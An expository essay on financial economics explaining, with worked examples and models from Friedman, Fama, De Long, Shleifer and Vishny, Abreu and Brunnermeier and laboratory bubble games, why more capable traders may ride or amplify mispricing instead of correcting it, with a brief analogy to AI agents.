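# Why more capable agents may amplify collective errors instead of correcting them

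## The expectation that skilled traders correct prices

A collective error is a gap between the truth and what a group's combined actions or beliefs imply. Financial markets offer well-studied cases, since a market price is a single number that thousands of people produce together. Economists have long expected skilled traders to shrink such errors, because anyone who knows better than the crowd can make money by trading against it, and the trade moves the price toward the truth. *Price Destabilizing Speculation* (Hart and Kreps, 1986) traces the debate about speculators back to Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill. Later writers usually cite two versions of this argument, one from the economist Milton Friedman in 1953 and the other from *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* (Fama, 1965).

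### An asset worth 60 that trades at 90

Suppose a share pays its owner 3 a year for ever, and a safe bank deposit pays 5 per cent. The share's fundamental value is what those payments are worth today, regardless of what other people will give for the share. *Information, Bubbles, and the Efficient Markets Hypothesis* defines it as the present value of the payments, discounted at the risk-free interest rate. The payment due in one year is worth 3/1.05 today, the payment due in two years is worth 3/1.05², and the whole series adds up to 3/0.05, or 60, which is also the deposit that would earn 3 a year. Every competent analyst would get 60 in this example. Real companies pay uncertain amounts, so analysts have to estimate both the payments and a suitable discount rate, and they disagree.

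If the share trades at 90, the mispricing is the gap of 30 between its price and its value. The share is in a bubble if its price stays that far above value for some time. A buyer at 90 earns 3 a year, or 3.3 per cent, which is less than the deposit pays. The purchase makes sense only to somebody who has misjudged the payments or expects to sell the share for more.

Some of the people who pay 90 are noise traders, who trade for reasons unconnected with fundamental value. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) takes the term from the economist Fischer Black, who used it for investors who act on noise as if it were information. They may follow a stockbroker's tip or a pattern in a chart, or be too sure of themselves. Trend followers are noise traders who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

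A sophisticated agent knows of the error, or at least estimates the truth better than the crowd does. If she owns the share, she can sell it. If she doesn't, she can sell short by borrowing a share, selling it at 90, buying one back once the price has fallen to 60, and returning it. She gains 30, minus the lender's fee and the yearly payments of 3 that she owes the lender in the meantime. If the price rises to 120 first, she is down 30, and her potential loss has no upper limit. Either kind of sale puts more shares on offer, so the price falls.

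Strictly, arbitrage means making a riskless profit by buying and selling the same thing at the same time at two different prices. Economists who write about bubbles use the word more loosely, for any trade against a mispricing, and call those who make such trades arbitrageurs. A paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia gives "smart money" and "fundamentalist" traders as other names for them.

### Friedman: those who push prices the wrong way go broke

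Friedman's essay "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates" grew out of a 1950 memorandum for a US government agency in Paris, according to *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969* (Tavlas, 2023). Most economists then wanted governments to fix exchange rates, and Friedman had to answer people who thought speculators would make floating rates unstable.

Buying raises a price and selling lowers it, so a speculator who pushes a price away from its proper level must buy when it is already high or sell when it is already low. Anyone who, on average, trades this way loses money. Friedman therefore wrote that calling speculation destabilising is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". A speculator who buys the share at 90 and has to sell at 60 loses a third of the stake, and three such losses in a row leave less than 30 of every 100 that the speculator started with.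 Before long, this person has too little money to move any price. The speculators who remain are those who buy low and sell high, and each of their trades brings the price closer to its proper level. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) calls this mechanism Darwinian, which is fair, because losses remove the unsuccessful speculators without anyone having to supervise the market or teach its members.

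De Long and colleagues dispute the argument, which they divide into two claims. The first is that arbitrageurs trade against mistaken investors, or noise traders, and so keep the price close to value. The second is that noise traders lose money to the arbitrageurs and eventually disappear. If both claims hold, noise traders cannot move a price far or for long.

Friedman reasoned this out from first principles, and Tavlas points out that the essay contains no empirical evidence. Friedman did allow an exception. Under the system of the time, a government held its currency at an official rate and changed that rate only under heavy pressure. Speculators could see which way any change would go, and if none came they lost little more than some interest. Friedman thought that this arrangement "practically insures a maximum of destabilizing speculation". The economist Harry Johnson, who made much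 the same case in 1969, thought "destabilizing" was the wrong word here, since the speculators were betting against an official price that might itself be wrong. The exception still matters for the main argument, because losses can weed out bad speculators only where being wrong is expensive.

### Fama: skilled sellers stop the bubble early

Fama came to the subject through a different question, whether past price changes help to predict future ones. If they don't, prices follow what statisticians call a random walk. Fama saw no strong reason to accept the simplest justification for a random walk, which is that individual misjudgements are independent and cancel out. Some investors are opinion leaders, and one person who thinks a share is too cheap may attract others who agree and persuade a few more without good reason. These are correlated errors, which agents make together, so adding more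 agents does not average them away. If nothing corrected them, they would push the price well above or below the share's intrinsic value (Fama's term for fundamental value).

Fama expected traders who are very good at estimating intrinsic value to notice when a bubble begins to push up the price. Because they expect the price to fall back eventually, they have an incentive to sell or sell short. If there are enough of these traders, the bubble may burst before it gets under way, or never form. In the example, they would start selling at perhaps 63 or 65, and the price would never reach 90. This is a stronger claim than Friedman's, in which destabilising speculators go broke only after they have done their damage.

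According to Fama, skilled chart readers can also help. They have only a vague idea of what the share is worth, but they have studied how prices behave and sell too when they recognise a run of the kind that usually reverses. If they have enough resources, their selling brings the price closer to value. Chart readers who succeed at this eventually lose their advantage, because a pattern disappears once enough people exploit it. The value analysts keep theirs because new information about companies keeps arriving.

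Fama writes only that sophisticated traders "may" cause bubbles to burst if there are "many" of them. The textbook version mostly drops these qualifications. For example, Econlib, an economics reference site, explains that analysts' search for mispriced stocks, and the trading that follows, make the market efficient and cause prices to reflect intrinsic values.

### What has to be true for this to work

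Skilled traders first need enough capital to correct a price. If noise traders want to buy a million shares at 90, someone has to sell them a million shares, and a few traders who see the mispricing but have small accounts cannot.

The sellers also have to be able to wait, because Fama's traders expect the price to return only "eventually". A short seller who has to close the position before then takes a loss, even if the estimate of 60 was good. Brunnermeier and Nagel, in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, quote a 2001 remark by Friedman: "Had I followed my own advice, I would have lost my shirt."

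For skilled traders to correct a price, trading against the error must be profitable, and more profitable than any other trade on offer. Friedman thought this followed from what it means to buy low and sell high. Hart and Kreps reply that speculators buy when a price is likely to rise, which isn't always when it is low. Their example is a storable crop that normally sells for $10, but in one period out of a hundred demand surges and the price reaches $1,000. A warning sign precedes every boom, though nine times out of ten the sign is a false alarm. Speculators who see it buy 50 units for $500, of which 30 survive storage. A one-in-ten chance of selling 30 units at $1,000 is worth $3,000, so the purchase is an excellent bet. Usually, though, no boom follows. If no new sign has appeared either, the speculators sell their 30 units into a market that already has 100 fresh ones, and the price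 drops to $9. This happens about 8 per cent of the time. Without speculators, the price would have stayed at $10 except in a boom.

These speculators are rational and profit on average, yet they make the price less stable. Hart and Kreps admit they "cooked" the numbers to get so clean a result, and they claim only that speculation can destabilise prices. Their example shows that profitable speculation need not stabilise prices. But everyone in the model knows the true odds, so the speculators have no mistaken crowd to exploit, and the example does not yet show a skilled trader profiting from somebody else's mistake by making it bigger.

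Finally, the error has to end because it is an error, and soon enough for the trader to count on it. Fama assumed that sophisticated traders in general feel that prices tend to move toward intrinsic values. This assumption is reasonable when something forces the price toward its value, as with a bond that repays a fixed sum next March. *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* (1993) gives a counterexample to Friedman, but it also includes a case with transient monetary shocks in which he is right. Speculators buy a temporarily weak currency because they can expect it to recover, and their buying steadies it.

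A share that pays 3 a year for ever has no such date. John Maynard Keynes described the difficulty in 1936, in an example that the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research quotes. He wrote that it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe to be worth 30 if you also believe that the market will value it at 20 in three months. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the bubble. Selling short at 90 is a poor idea for anyone who must settle in three months and expects the price to be 110 by then.

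Economists call actions strategic substitutes when an agent gains by moving the opposite way from others, and strategic complements when an agent gains by moving the same way. Trades are substitutes in Fama's market, where a skilled trader gains more by selling the more the crowd overpays, and complements in Keynes's, where a trader who expects others to buy does best to buy before them.

### Correcting, riding and manipulating

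A sophisticated agent who sees the share at 90 can correct the error, ride it or manipulate the price. Correcting means acting to shrink the error, here by selling or selling short. Riding means knowingly going along with the error and planning to get out before it ends. A rider buys at 90 and hopes to sell at 110. The share pays only 3 over the year, so the price must reach 91.50 just to match the 5 per cent deposit, and the rider depends on the mispricing getting larger. Manipulating means enlarging the error on purpose to profit from those who follow. A manipulator might buy heavily at 90 to drive the price to 100, wait while trend followers take it to 120, and sell to them. By then the mispricing has doubled from 30 to 60.

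Riders and manipulators differ more in intention than in immediate effect, since a rider's purchases also push the price up. A trader can also choose not to trade, leaving others to set the price. Brunnermeier and Nagel list three possible reasons why rational speculation might fail to prevent a bubble: speculators do not notice it, they notice it but find it too risky or too difficult to bet against, or they have an incentive to ride it. All three look from the outside like an absence of short sellers, but only the last involves skilled traders adding to demand.

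### Which kind of skill?

The classical argument is much more convincing for some kinds of capability than for others. Capability can mean estimating the truth well, predicting other agents well, or being able to act fast and at scale. Most professional investors have some of each, but it helps to imagine traders who have only one.

A trader who can only estimate value knows that the share is worth 60 but has no opinion about next month's price. This knowledge gives the trader no reason to buy at 90 and, if anything, a reason to sell. The trader may lack the money or the nerve to sell, but any trade based on this skill alone would help correct the price.

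Skill at predicting other agents can push prices either toward value or away from it. A trader who foresees that the crowd will lose interest next week sells, and one who foresees three more months of enthusiasm buys. Fama's chart readers correct prices only because he assumes they expect a return to intrinsic value. If they expected an overpriced share to keep rising, the same skill would lead them to buy it. *Reflections on the Role and Functioning of the Organized Exchanges* (Hirshleifer, 1971) makes a similar distinction. Speculators who buy shares priced below their value, and short those priced above it, act as "repairmen" who bring prices closer to values, while purely technical speculation may promote wide price swings that misrepresent values.

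Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Contestants need to guess what the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too, so a good eye for beauty is little use. In *The general theory of employment, interest and money*, Keynes wrote that an investor who works from long-term value leads "much more laborious days" and runs greater risks than one who tries "to guess better than the crowd how the crowd will behave". If he is right, Friedman's sorting mechanism works in the opposite direction. Losses remove traders regardless of what they know about value, so where guessing the crowd pays better than valuing companies, the survivors will be good at guessing the crowd.

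Speed and scale amplify the effect of whatever a trader decides to do. A fund that can sell a million shares in a second could end the bubble at 90 on its own, but it could also buy a million shares just as quickly and push the price to 120.

The same applies outside the stock market. A false rumour is also a collective error, and someone who knows it is false can rebut it, repeat it to please an audience, or embellish it for gain, but can't bet against it by short selling. AI agents now trade, give advice and write much of what people read, and "more capable" is as ambiguous for them as it is for fund managers. A new model might be better at working out what is true, or better at anticipating what people and other models will do next. Or it might only be faster and cheaper to run in thousands of copies, all of which would share any mistake in the original.

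## Why a trader who sees a bubble may stay in it

### The cost of being early

Fama's skilled sellers have to wait for the price to fall, and while they wait, noise traders may push it higher. De Long and colleagues call this danger noise-trader risk, and it exists even when the company's payments are certain.

To isolate the danger, they imagine two assets that pay the same fixed income for ever. Investors can create or redeem the first at will, so its price never leaves 1. The second exists in a fixed quantity, and everyone who buys it must sell it one period later to whoever is then in the market. Some of those buyers will be noise traders in an unknown mood. The price of the second asset works out as

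p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

Here μ is the noise traders' share of the market, ρ is their current misjudgement of the future price, ρ\* is its average and σ² is its variance. The interest rate is r, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. Without noise traders, μ is zero and the price is 1. The second term raises the price when noise traders are more optimistic than usual, and the third raises it when they are optimistic on average. The last term lowers the price because no investor, skilled or not, will pay full value for an asset whose resale price depends on the noise traders' changing mood.

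The skilled investors in this model trade against the error, but they take smaller positions the more the resale price varies, so they only partly correct the price. Noise traders may even earn more than the skilled investors, whereas Friedman expected losses to drive them out of the market. If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky asset and so collect more of the extra return it offers for bearing the risk that their own trading creates.

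### A fund that is right and still has to close

De Long and colleagues assume that skilled investors dislike risk and have to sell soon. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains that professionals often have to sell soon because they manage other people's money. Fama's argument works best when a great many traders each bet a little against the error. Shleifer and Vishny reply that it is mostly a few specialists who know what the asset is worth, not the millions of small traders. The specialists' clients can't follow the strategy, so they judge the specialists by past returns.

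Shleifer and Vishny describe the clients' behaviour with one number, a. If a fund's investments turn each dollar of capital into x dollars, the fund has ax + 1 − a dollars after clients add or withdraw money. When a is 1, clients neither add nor withdraw money after a loss. When a is 2, they withdraw a dollar for every dollar the fund loses.

Suppose a fund with 100 million of its clients' money shorts a million shares at 90. Its broker requires the fund's capital to stay above a quarter of the cost of buying the shares back. The price climbs to 120 and the fund loses 30 million. If a is 2, clients withdraw another 30 million, which leaves 40 million. Then the price climbs to 150 and the fund loses 30 million more. It now has 10 million, but the broker requires 37.5 million and the remaining clients want their money back. The fund buys back the shares at 150 and closes, having lost 60 million,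 a month before the price reaches 60.

If the clients had left their money in the fund, it would have had 40 million when the price was 150, just enough to satisfy the broker, and would have finished with 130 million. Instead, the only trader who knew what the shares were worth ended up buying a million of them at the top of the bubble.

Clients who withdraw after a loss may be acting reasonably, because they cannot tell whether it came from bad luck, a deepening of the error that the fund is betting against, or a poor manager. If they were certain of the manager's skill, a wider mispricing would be a reason to invest more. Managers make their skill harder to judge by keeping their methods secret so that rivals can't copy them. Clients will therefore be patient with a manager who is good at valuation only if they can recognise that skill. Managers who foresee withdrawals also bet less at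 the start, which weakens the correction of the mispricing before any client leaves.

The problem remains even when the end date is known. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of two contracts for the same German bonds, one trading in London at 240,000 marks and the other in Frankfurt at 245,000. The two prices must meet when the contracts expire, so a trader who buys in London and sells short in Frankfurt is sure to profit if he can hold both positions until then. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, he must immediately pay the exchange there 5,000 marks. If he doesn't have the money, he must close the trade early at a loss.

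Data on funds fit this picture. *Payoff Complementarities and Financial Fragility* (2010) reports that clients of mutual funds withdraw more money after bad returns when the fund holds assets that are hard to sell, which gives each client more reason to leave before the others do. The pattern disappears in funds owned mostly by large investors. Hedge funds can use lockups, which stop clients from withdrawing for a time, but *Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* estimates that lockups only partly solve the problem. It estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, and that the average among managers who survive a year is 0.8.

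All of these traders correct too little or give up too soon. None of them has a reason to own the share at 90.

### Traders who could end the bubble and don't

In the model in *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), skilled traders hold an overpriced asset even though they don't mind risk, have no deadline, and together have more than enough money to bring the price down.

The price starts at 1 and grows at a rate g, which is higher than the interest rate r. Good news justifies this growth until a random moment, t₀. Before t₀, the chance that the justification will run out in the next week is always the same, and λ is the corresponding yearly rate. After t₀, enthusiasts who believe in a new economy keep the price growing at g. A crash would then wipe out a share β of the price, and β increases for as long as the bubble lasts.

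The skilled traders find out one after another, at an even pace, over a window of length η. Each then knows that the asset is overpriced, but not whether she is among the first or the last to notice. The bubble bursts as soon as a share κ of the skilled traders has sold, because the enthusiasts can't absorb more than that. If too few sell, it bursts on its own at a fixed time after t₀. Only those who sell before the crash get the high price, and because κ is less than 1, some skilled traders would be too late if they all tried to sell at the same time.

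The traders need each other to burst the bubble, but they also compete to sell before it bursts. A trader who sells alone, years early, misses most of the boom, while one who sells a day after the crash loses everything she gained from the bubble. The best time to sell is just before the share of traders who have sold reaches κ, the level that triggers the crash. Holding can be profitable for skilled traders as a group because their profits come from the enthusiasts.

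### The rule for selling

Consider a trader who is deciding whether to hold for one more short stretch of time, Δ. If the bubble survives, holding earns her (g − r)Δ more, per unit of money, than selling and putting the proceeds in the bank. If it bursts, she loses β. Let h be the crash hazard, the rate at which she expects the bubble to burst given that it has lasted until now. The chance of a crash during the stretch is then hΔ, and her expected loss is hΔβ. She should hold as long as hβ is less than g − r, or

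h < (g − r)/β

Suppose the price grows 10 percentage points a year faster than a bank deposit, and a crash would wipe out 40 per cent of it. The threshold hazard rate is then 0.10/0.40, or 0.25 a year. At that rate, the extra return from holding for a month is about 0.83 per cent, which equals the expected loss from a 2.1 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent. If the hazard rate stays constant at 0.25, the chance of a crash within the year is 22 per cent. A trader who puts that chance at 15 per cent should therefore stay in, even if she knows exactly what the asset is worth and is sure that the price will eventually collapse. Her knowledge of the asset's value affects her decision only through β, the size of the loss.

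The threshold falls as the bubble grows, and is 0.17 if a crash would cost 60 per cent. Her estimate of the hazard rises, because she knows that others may have found out before her, and she sells when it reaches the threshold. Managers who lose clients by missing a boom have a further reason to wait, since selling costs them fees as well as returns. Abreu and Brunnermeier mention such a penalty in a footnote and find that it doesn't change the structure of their results.

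To find the date of the crash, suppose that every trader holds for the same time τ after finding out. A share κ of them knows after a time ηκ, and the last of these sells τ later, so the bubble bursts at t₀ + ηκ + τ. When a particular trader's turn to sell comes, the survival of the bubble tells her that at most a share κ found out before she did. Given this, her hazard is λ/(1 − e^(−ληκ)), which for small λ is close to 1/(ηκ). Setting it equal to (g − r)/β gives the share of the price that the crash destroys:

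β\* = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ))/λ

Economists normally rule out a bubble that must end by a known date by reasoning backwards. If everyone knows that it must end by Friday, everyone sells on Thursday, so it ends on Thursday, so everyone sells on Wednesday, and so on until it never starts. In this model, if the others sell earlier, the crash comes earlier but is also smaller, so a trader risks a smaller loss by staying in. Each step of the reasoning therefore moves the selling date back by less than the one before, and the date stops moving before the bubble is ruled out.

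The traders also lack common knowledge of the bubble. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. A share κ of traders knows of the bubble at t₀ + ηκ, but a share κ doesn't know that a share κ knows until t₀ + 2ηκ.

If the window is wide enough, or the enthusiasts can absorb enough selling, the skilled traders never burst the bubble. Each still chooses when to sell, but fewer than κ have sold by the final date.

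### What more capable traders change

We can use the formula for β\* to work out what happens when skilled traders become better at noticing mispricing. Suppose the price grows 20 percentage points a year faster than a deposit, λ is 0.05 a year, half of the skilled traders must sell to cause a crash, and fundamental value grows at the interest rate after t₀. Suppose also that the final date is too far away to matter.

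| Awareness window η | Half of the traders know after | Each trader holds, after finding out, for | Loss in the crash | Loss if everyone sold on finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 month | 20% | 18% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 5 months | 38% | 33% |
| 8 years | 4 years | 2.5 years | 73% | 55% |

When traders notice a bubble within a narrower window of time, the crash comes sooner and is smaller. Abreu and Brunnermeier prove this in general, and the bubble shrinks to nothing as the differences in what traders know disappear. If greater capability means that all skilled traders spot an error closer together in time, Abreu and Brunnermeier's model is evidence against the idea that capability amplifies errors.

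The last two columns separate the effect of riding the bubble from the effect of discovering it slowly. With a two-year window, riding adds less than two percentage points to the loss, and nearly the whole bubble exists because people were slow to notice it. Riding does serious harm when skilled traders are badly out of step with each other, as with an eight-year window, where it adds 17 points.

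The effect of better skill therefore depends on who gets it. A method that reaches every trader at once narrows the window. If it reaches only some, those traders find out sooner and the others don't, so the window may widen. If skilled traders control more money relative to the enthusiasts, a smaller share of them can burst the bubble, so κ falls and the crash comes sooner. More money in the enthusiasts' hands raises κ and delays the crash. A faster boom also delays it, because a higher g makes each extra month of holding worth more.

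### Why a small piece of news can set off a crash

The traders lack a way to sell at the same moment, and public news can provide one. Abreu and Brunnermeier add to their model unpredictable public events that contain no information about the asset's value. If traders who have known of the bubble for some time expect each other to sell when such an event occurs, each of them does best to sell, and the bubble may burst.

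The event that prompts traders to sell together has to be a surprise. A date they all know in advance, such as Friday 13 April 2001, would not work, because anyone who expected a mass sale on the Friday would sell on the Thursday.

A synchronised sale can also fail. If too few traders have found out about the bubble by then, the enthusiasts absorb the shares and the price holds. Everyone then learns that the bubble started later than they had feared and can't yet be close to bursting. Those who have just sold buy back in, along with some who had left earlier, and the bubble is less likely to burst than before. Similarly, a sudden dip in the price either turns into a full crash or ends in a rebound, and after a rebound traders are slower to sell at the next dip.

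This explains how a crash can follow trivial news, but it is little help in predicting which news will trigger one. Traders must somehow agree on what counts as a signal. Abreu and Brunnermeier recall that US trade figures drove the market in the 1980s, whereas in the late 1990s traders ignored them and reacted to statements by Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank. The model also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the news.

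### A worthless asset in the laboratory

In real markets, nobody can be sure that a high price was a mistake. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the asset's value themselves. In *The Bubble Game*, Moinas and Pouget (2012) told their subjects that the asset was worth nothing.

Three players take turns in a random order that they don't know. The first sees a price that is a power of ten, and each later player sees a price ten times the previous one. Each player has 1 euro, and outside financiers (in practice the experimenters) cover the rest of the price. A player who declines to buy keeps the euro. A player who buys gets 10 euros if they resell and nothing if they can't.

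In some versions the experimenters capped the first price. With a cap of 1, the three prices must be 1, 10 and 100. Whoever sees 100 is last and should refuse. The player who sees 10 should foresee that and refuse too, and the player who sees 1 should in turn foresee this second refusal and also refuse. With a cap of 10,000, the highest possible price is a million, and a player who sees a price of 1 needs six steps of this reasoning to conclude that she shouldn't buy. Without a cap, nobody can be certain of being last. Buying then makes sense if the others buy, although the *Supplement to "The Bubble Game"* (Moinas and Pouget, 2013) proves that there is always also an equilibrium in which everyone refuses.

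The main experiment had 234 business students in Toulouse, who each played once. Many bought under a cap, where nobody should logically buy. They bought more often when the price was further from the maximum, so that refusing took more steps of reasoning, and when they were less likely to be last. Moinas and Pouget call this a snowball effect. Among players who saw a price of 1 or 10, and so couldn't be last, 77 per cent of those with a cap bought, as did all of those without one. Executive MBA students in a separate run also speculated, as did subjects who played the game five times.

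Three of the 29 players who knew that they were last bought anyway. Their mistakes change the expected payoffs for everyone before them. If the last player errs at this rate, a player who knows that she is second can expect 10 × 3/29, or 1.03 euros, from buying and 1 euro from declining. Since the two are nearly equal, she will buy fairly often, which makes buying a very good bet for the player before her.

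A comparison of theories of the players' reasoning gave a similar result. A theory in which people make mistakes, make costly mistakes less often, and expect the same of others fitted the data better than the standard alternative, in which each player thinks the others reason less deeply. A player who is good at both logic and predicting people has a reason to buy an asset that she knows is worthless, whereas a player who is good only at logic refuses to buy it.

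### Clock games

*Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) tested the Abreu–Brunnermeier mechanism more directly, with small groups of traders instead of a vast crowd. Six people watch a price that rises 2 per cent about every half-second. In each of these periods there is a 1 per cent chance that the true value stops growing. After it stops, each player gets a private message saying so, with a random delay. The first three to sell receive the price at which they sold, and the other three get only the true value.

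In the experiment, 192 Berkeley students played 45 rounds each (35 in one session). The messages arrived over a window of 90 periods in some sessions and 50 in others. In a third set of sessions, the window was 90 periods but players could see each other's sales. Brunnermeier and Morgan analysed only rounds 21 to 45, when behaviour had settled.

| Version | Predicted life of the bubble, in periods | Observed life |
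|---|---|---|
| 90-period window | 62 | 43 |
| 50-period window | 26 | 26 |
| 90-period window, visible sales | 28 | 32 |

The narrower window shortened the bubble, as the model implies. A player who knew exactly when the others had received their messages would sell just before the sale that ends the bubble. If all the players knew, each would try to sell before the others, until hardly anyone waited. With a wide window, they know too little about each other's timing to do this.

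Players also sold much sooner after the first sale when they could see it. The second sale came about 4 periods after the first, compared with 23 when sales were hidden. In theory, if sales are visible and there are very many players, nobody waits at all. So traders who can watch each other closely and react fast should produce shorter bubbles. However, the first seller waited about as long after the message whether or not others could see the sale.

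In the wide-window sessions, people sold well before the theory's optimal time. *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, a later study of the same kind of game, found that subjects waited less when they had to decide as the price rose than when they committed to a selling time in advance. A model in which anxiety grows after the message arrives reproduces this pattern. Although better detection shortens these bubbles, as the narrow-window result showed, better timing can lengthen them. Players who calculated the best moment to sell and waited for it would have kept the bubble going for about 62 periods, whereas nervous students let it last 43.

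### The 2026 reworking

Abreu and Brunnermeier do not specify what the asset pays. They assume the price it falls to after a crash and a limit on how long a bubble can last. *Finite Bubbles, Infinite Bubbles, and Crypto Assets* (Araujo and Doblas-Madrid, 2026) derives both from what the asset pays and what traders can afford.

In their version, the asset pays one dividend at an uncertain date, and traders receive different hints about when. The dividend grows by a factor D for each period of delay. Traders invest their incomes in the asset, so its price grows as fast as those incomes, by a factor G each period. The 2003 model is the special case in which D and G are equal.

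If D is larger than G, a dividend due late enough is worth more than the price will ever reach, so a bubble can form only if the dividend is due fairly early. If D is smaller than G, the price eventually exceeds the value, whenever the dividend is due.

The extreme case is an asset that never pays anything, such as the joke cryptocurrencies known as meme coins. Everybody knows that it is worthless, and knows that everybody else knows, but a bubble is still possible as long as traders disagree about when it will end. This weakens the reassuring result about η, because perfect valuation shared by all traders removes any doubt about whether the asset is overpriced, but not the doubt about when traders will exit, which sustains this kind of bubble.

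Such a bubble needs very fast growth. One period before her planned sale, a trader thinks it slightly more likely than not that the group ahead of her is about to sell and that she will be caught in the crash. If a crash would cost her everything, the price must at least double over that period, relative to a safe investment, for waiting to be worthwhile. A period is the gap between one group's exit and the next, which might be very short for a meme coin. It is hard to imagine a national stock market growing that much between exits.

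Araujo and Doblas-Madrid's model also differs from the 2003 model in having more than one equilibrium. When growth is fast enough in their baseline case, there is an equilibrium for every holding time from zero up to the maximum. Skill can't determine which one occurs, because equally skilled traders will sell immediately if they all expect each other to, and wait if they expect each other to wait.

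### Objections to the assumptions

Abreu and Brunnermeier themselves raise the most serious objection to their 2003 model. In the model, sales by skilled traders don't affect the price until a share κ of them has sold. If each sale lowered the price a little, as in real markets, the first dip would reveal when the bubble began and end the traders' uncertainty. They expect their main results to hold in a market where random price movements hide the sales, but they don't prove it. The clock games suggest that the objection matters, since people left almost together when sales were visible.

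Abreu and Brunnermeier also assume that all the professionals eventually agree the asset is overpriced. Real professionals argue about this until the end, and some believe in the new economy as firmly as anyone. Abreu and Brunnermeier think such disagreement would only make bubbles last longer, which seems right, since a trader who isn't sure there is a bubble has less reason to sell.

The model is also limited as an account of amplification, because it assumes that the skilled traders own the asset from the start and that the price grows at g whether they hold it or not. By waiting to sell, they let the bubble last longer and so grow larger, but they never make it grow faster. A real trader who joins a boom late has to buy at 90, and her order pushes up the price that others are watching.

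## Buying ahead of trend followers, by people and by learning algorithms

In a market with trend followers, a skilled trader can profit by buying before they do, and her order helps attract them by raising the price. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989; final version 1990) models such a market. Skilled traders in this model push the price away from value, and adding more of them can make prices swing further from it, whereas in the same economists' model of noise-trader risk, skilled traders correct the price too little.

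### Four days of trading

The model, as Arnold and Brunner (2012) set it out in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, runs for four days, numbered 0 to 3, and has a single asset that pays out on day 3. The payoff is the news, Φ, which is 1 if the news is good, plus a random amount that averages zero and that nobody learns until the asset pays. Prices are measured from the asset's value before any news, so a price of 0 means no change from that value.

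Three groups trade. Informed speculators learn the news on day 1. Value investors learn it on day 2, and they buy α units for every 1 that the price is below their estimate of value, or sell α units for every 1 that it is above. Trend followers buy β units on day 2 for every 1 that the price rose on day 1. Nobody owns the asset at the start, so every buyer needs a short seller.

Let the news be good, with α = 1 and β = 0.5. If the market has no speculators, nobody knows the news on day 1 and the price stays at 0. The trend followers see no rise and do nothing. On day 2 the value investors learn the news and the price rises to 1, the asset's average payoff, but never above it.

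Suppose speculators now enter and bid the price up to 1 on day 1. That price is correct, but it is a rise of 1, so the trend followers buy half a unit on day 2. By then the other traders all know that the asset is worth 1, and they will sell half a unit only at 1.50. A speculator who foresees 1.50 will pay 1.40 on day 1. But if the day-1 price goes to 1.50, the trend followers buy 0.75 and the day-2 price becomes 1.75. Each increase in the day-1 price raises the day-2 price by half as much, so the two become equal at 2.

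The formula says the same thing in one step. On day 2 the trend followers buy βp, the others sell α(p − Φ), and the two amounts must be equal:

p = αΦ/(α − β) = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

| Day | What happens | Price without speculators | Price with speculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No news | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Speculators learn the news | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Value investors learn it; trend followers react to day 1 | 1 | 2 |
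| 3 | The asset pays out | 1 on average | 1 on average |

The trend followers buy one unit at 2 and get back 1 on average. Competition among the speculators eliminates any profit from buying early, since they pay 2 on day 1 and sell at 2 on day 2. They make their money on day 2 by short selling an asset worth 1 at a price of 2. Together they have the same effect as a manipulator, although none of them sets out to bait the trend followers. Each is too small to move the price and buys only because she expects it to rise.

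On day 1 the price is wrong by 1 in both columns, too low in the first and too high in the second. The speculators make the market worse off on day 2, when the price would otherwise have been right. With weaker trend followers (β = 0.25), the speculators take the price to 1.33, which cuts the day-1 error from 1 to 0.33 but leaves an error of 0.33 on day 2. Some people would accept the day-2 error to get the news into the price a day sooner.

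### What the result needs

The model has a sensible price only if β is smaller than α, meaning that trend followers react less strongly to a price rise than the other traders react to a mispricing. As β approaches α, the price rises without limit. It is 5 when β is 0.8 and 10 when β is 0.9.

The payoff must also be risky. If the asset were certain to pay 1, selling it short at 2 would guarantee a profit, and speculators would keep selling until the price was back at 1. In the model, α is inversely proportional to the variance of the random part of the payoff. Halving that variance doubles α to 2 and lowers the peak from 2 to 1.33.

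A less obvious requirement is credit. The number of speculators doesn't appear in the formula, so a few of them move the price to 2 just as many would. They can do this because they know on day 1 exactly what the price will be on day 2, so they will take a position of any size. If speculators make up 1 per cent of the traders who aren't trend followers, each has to hold 198 units on day 1, while the average trend follower buys one unit the next day. Few real lenders would finance that, so the shortage of capital that stops a fund from correcting a bubble also limits how far it can inflate one.

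The finding that most weakens the 1990 result comes from Arnold and Brunner, who add one more trading day before the payoff and assume that trend followers react only to the latest price change. In this version, speculators hold the price at 1 throughout, whereas without them it reaches 1.50. They have the same information and foresight as before, but when the trend followers buy on day 2, a speculator can now sell short to them and buy back on day 3, when they lose interest, at a price she already knows. She takes no risk, so she asks for no premium. Foresight about the trend followers steadies the price here because they leave while the market is still open.

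In general, the outcome depends on how strongly trend followers still react, on the last trading day before the payoff, to the price jump that came with the news. If their memory is short, early news causes little mispricing. If they never forget the jump, they drive the price up even without speculators. With the same α and β but several more trading days, the price without speculators climbs from 1 to 1.50, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2; speculators only make it reach 2 immediately.

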